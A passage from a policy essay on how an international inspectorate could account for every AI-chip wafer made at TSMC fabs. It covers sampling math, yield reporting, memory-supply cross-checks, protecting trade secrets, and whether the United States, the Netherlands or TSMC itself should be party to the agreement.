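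After the fab, the wafers go to other plants for cutting and packaging. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a chain of custody in which the last recorded holder answers for anything that goes missing. The chain ends when a directory lists the chip's identity number with its owner's name. Seals on the wafer carriers would help reveal tampering between plants. The IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year, according to Baker, so the method is well tried.

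Scher and Thiergart rate inspections and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible and think they could be ready in less than a year. That timeline seems reasonable for cameras, seals and stocktaking. Instruments that both TSMC and Beijing trusted might take longer, because TSMC would worry about what they recorded and Beijing would worry about who had built them.

Even with a perfect count, inspectors would not know who really bought the chips. The House Select Committee on China says Huawei obtained millions of processors from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo. TSMC may have counted all of those wafers correctly but recorded them under the wrong customer. Inspectors would therefore have to check buyers and later visit the data centres.

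Those visits can fail too. In the American smuggling case against three people linked to Super Micro, prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped the real servers to China, then showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes from this case that inspectors should check that the equipment works and that the people showing it are who they claim to be.

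### One missing wafer

Suppose someone removes one finished wafer of processors for NVIDIA's H100. The wafer holds about 60 processors. It has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres and each processor takes up 814, so about 87 would fit if no space were wasted, but rectangular processors leave gaps around the edge of a circular wafer.

Some of the 60 will not work. TSMC keeps its yield (the share that works) secret, so this example assumes 50% to 80%. The wafer then provides 30 to 48 working processors, two to three times the 16 that the 2025 draft allows in an undeclared group. Under the draft's assumptions, these processors could complete a forbidden training run in 8 to 13 months, instead of the two years that 16 would need. Newer NVIDIA chips combine two large processors in one package, so a wafer provides fewer but more powerful chips, and the problem is much the same.

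A hypothetical fab might start 50,000 such wafers a month. A 99.9% accurate count could miss 50 of them, or 1,500 to 2,400 chips, which would be enough for about 100 undeclared groups every month.

Inspectors could not solve this by checking a sample. Baker gives a formula for how many items they must examine:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of items on the list, M is the number missing and p is the chance of noticing a gap. If 50 wafers out of 50,000 were missing, inspectors could ask to see about 2,300 at random and have a 90% chance of finding a gap. If only one were missing, they would have to see 45,000 for the same chance. (This second figure is simply 90% of the total, because the formula allows for picking the same wafer twice.) Sampling from the list would not reveal a wafer that the fab had never listed.

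The inspectorate would therefore have to account for every wafer. This would be easier than measuring powders and scrap, as nuclear inspectors often must, because each wafer is a separate object with its own identity code, and fabs already track wafers by computer. Inspectors would mainly have to check that the fab's tracking records were complete and had not been falsified.

Yield is the weaker point, because a fab that reported a yield of 50% when the true figure was 80% could hide 18 working processors on every wafer, more than the limit of 16. Inspectors should therefore count rejects instead of accepting a percentage. The draft agreement treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, and the same rule should apply to processors that fail a test while still on the wafer. The number of processors on all the wafers must then equal the total shipped,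 in stock, and destroyed under supervision.

The fast memory attached to each processor offers a separate check. An H100 needs five stacks of it, so the stolen wafer would need 150 to 240 stacks to be of much use for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make this memory, and TSMC is not one of them. Their sales records could expose a false count in Taiwan. A thief would also need a plant that could package the chips, so losing a wafer would not by itself break the draft's limit.

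This level of accuracy would be of little use until governments had found the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company. The other 4.5 million are equivalent to roughly 100,000 wafers or more.

### Protecting TSMC's secrets

Counting rejects would reveal TSMC's yield, and inspectors might also learn about phone chips made on the same lines. To limit what they learn, the fab could register its masks, the patterned plates that print each design. Inspectors would then track in detail only the wafers printed with masks for AI chips, and would just count the rest.

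The raw records could stay on a computer inside the fab, under a joint seal. The inspectorate would learn only whether the sum balanced, and would open the records only if it did not. Someone would still need to check that a mask registered for a phone chip was not for an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest leaving design checks to a small group of experts from each country under strict security. TSMC would probably accept that more readily if the experts came from countries without a rival foundry.

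### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA's Board approved the nuclear agreement while Taipei still held China's seat. A new inspectorate would have no agreement to inherit, and Beijing could block a new one once the inspectorate had a governing council. The founders should therefore attach the full text of the new agreement to the treaty and instruct the head of the inspectorate to sign it. They should also copy the clause that lets Washington and Taipei replace their own agreement without a new vote.

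China was outside the IAEA when the nuclear inspections began, but it would help found this inspectorate. As with the nuclear inspections, China would have some reason to cooperate, because American inspection rights would revive if the inspectorate collapsed. But the same clause could tempt Washington to let it collapse, since only American officials would then be counting the chips that American companies bought. Washington should therefore have to share its results with every party, as in the table, and bring inspectors from a neutral country to confirm them.

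Washington also probably lacks the capacity to do the job. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and they think the $450 million the Trump administration has asked Congress to give it for fiscal year 2027 would still leave a gap. They suggest having BIS accredit private auditors, but no such scheme exists. If nobody has the staff to carry out inspections, the right to inspect would not worry Beijing or reassure anyone else.

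Fabs are also much busier than reactors. Checking the full inventory of a large nuclear site can take ten inspectors up to two weeks, and the operator generally has to shut the plant down. Shutting a fab for two weeks would lose its owner a great deal of money and delay customers around the world. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost less than ten times as much as nuclear inspections, as a share of the world economy. This assumes that inspectors can check production without interrupting it, and Baker warns that the cost could be much higher if they can't. The instruments would therefore have to work before the agreement took effect.

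### A different partner, or TSMC itself

The Netherlands could take America's place as the third party. TSMC relies on ASML for new EUV machines, parts and repairs, and the Dutch government could license these only for fabs that admit inspectors. That would be a more conventional use of export law than the foreign direct product rule, because the machines come from the Netherlands. It would also be consistent with *The Closing Window* (2026), which recommends that governments let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to accept verification.

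Beijing might trust Dutch inspectors somewhat more than American ones, since far fewer of the chips end up in Dutch data centres. But it resents Dutch limits on selling equipment to China, and The Hague may not want to act as an intermediary between Beijing and Taipei. Japan has similar leverage through its equipment and materials, but Beijing would probably object more to Japanese inspectors. South Korea makes most of the fast memory, but Samsung competes with TSMC, which would not want Korean inspectors in its fabs.

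Adding the Netherlands seems better than having it replace the United States. The United States has more influence over Taipei than the Netherlands does, and it would be unlikely to accept a system that excluded it. If the inspectorate failed, a joint American and Dutch team could take over, and neither government could report a false count without the other noticing.

TSMC could also sign for itself. US regulators already place duties directly on foundries. A January 2025 rule requires them to look more closely at their customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), although the House committee complains that the regulations are still ambiguous about exports from foundries. In a contract with the inspectorate, TSMC could promise to report its wafers, admit inspectors, and keep the cameras running. It could also accept arbitration and a financial penalty if it broke those promises. Nobody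 would have to decide whether Taiwan is a state, because companies routinely sign contracts with international bodies.

But a contract with TSMC could not replace a commitment from Taipei. A company cannot issue visas, give inspectors immunity or prosecute an employee who steals a wafer. Taipei could also order TSMC to stop cooperating, and the contract would not cover other firms that package and test the chips.

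An agreement with TSMC would work better as an annex. The nuclear agreement leaves practical details to "subsidiary arrangements" between the IAEA and each government, and TSMC could help write the equivalent for each fab. TSMC could also sign a trial version for one production line before the governments had agreed on anything. The trial would show whether inspectors could account for every wafer without stopping the line, which nobody seems to have tested in public.
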